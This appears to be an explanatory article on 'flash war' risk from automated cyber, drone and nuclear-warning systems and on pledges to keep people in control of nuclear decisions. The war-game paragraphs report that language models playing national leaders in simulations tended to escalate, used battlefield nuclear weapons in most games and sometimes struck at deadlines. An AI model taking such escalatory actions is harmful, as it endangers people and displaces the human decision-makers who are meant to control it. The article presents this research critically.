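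The fear of a flash war is more realistic in cyber conflict, where no missile has to fly between continents. Some defenders already let software isolate computers without human approval. If that software also attacked the intruder's computers, two governments' programs could attack each other faster than anyone could follow. They could also hit bystanders, because attackers often work through other people's machines. Governments have a good reason not to automate counterattacks, since it often takes days or longer to find out who is behind an attack.

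Drones at close range leave no time for a person to decide whether to fire. If two drones are one kilometre apart and fly towards each other at 50 metres a second each, they meet in ten seconds. An officer who needs 20 seconds to understand the situation can't decide in time, so commanders have to set the rules for firing beforehand. Under those rules, a mistaken shot could draw in every drone nearby before either side knew who had fired first.

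A clash like this would still be far from a war. Leaders would have hours or days to decide whether to send more forces, but they might know little about how the fighting started and might face pressure to treat it as deliberate. The risk is greater if the clash damages satellites, radars or communications that also serve nuclear forces. Hart and Goldwater asked in 1980 whether officers could cope with a real attack that began with "stray and erroneous data" in the warning system. An enemy's cyber operation could produce such data, and officers who expected such an operation might mistake an ordinary fault for the start of an attack.

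### War games and simulated crises

Nobody has fought a flash war, so researchers have used war games to study how one might start. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, ran one for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Their players managed a future crisis in East Asia in which autonomous weapons were common. Some players chose to switch their systems to autonomous modes to show the other side their resolve, and the systems' speed led to unintended escalation. A single game can reveal a possible path to war, but it can't be used to estimate how likely that path is.

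Researchers can repeat a war game many times when language models are the players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a model play eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, from negotiation to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models, and all of them tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict. A few games ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

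In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders of rival nuclear powers against each other in 21 games. The models used battlefield nuclear weapons in almost all of the games but rarely launched all-out nuclear attacks. No model gave in to its opponent, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply near the end of games with a known deadline.

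These results are a good reason not to let a language model command an army, but they are weak evidence for or against the flash war argument. The models took turns and had as long as they needed for each move, so the games did not test whether speed causes escalation. Payne's deadlines were a number of remaining turns, which is different from having three minutes to check a radar. The models also had only the researchers' text to go on, and no one would die if they chose badly. Different wording or a different list of actions could change the results. A better test of the argument would give two teams of officers automated systems of different speeds, run the same crisis many times, and record how often the teams noticed an accidental exchange in time to stop it.

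### Promises to keep people in control

Several nuclear powers have promised that people will decide on the use of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, a US defence act made it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear order. Russia did not join the 2022 or the 2024 statement.

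The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision, so a government could respect it and still let AI produce the warning that the decision depends on. The 2022 promise also covers the information that reaches the leader, which is where the failures of 1979, 1980 and 1983 occurred. Neither statement gives countries a way to inspect each other's command systems.

The Soviet Union considered giving up some of this control. In the 1980s it built Perimeter, a system that could send launch orders to missile silos if an attack had killed the leadership. Officials discussed letting the system issue the order without a person, and announcing this to the enemy during a crisis as a deterrent. Podvig finds that the idea had too little support among Soviet leaders and that the system never operated this way.

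A promise of human control does not give a president more time to decide. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts outside the US government would create more time by giving up the option of a prompt launch, because they fear that time pressure could start a nuclear war by accident.
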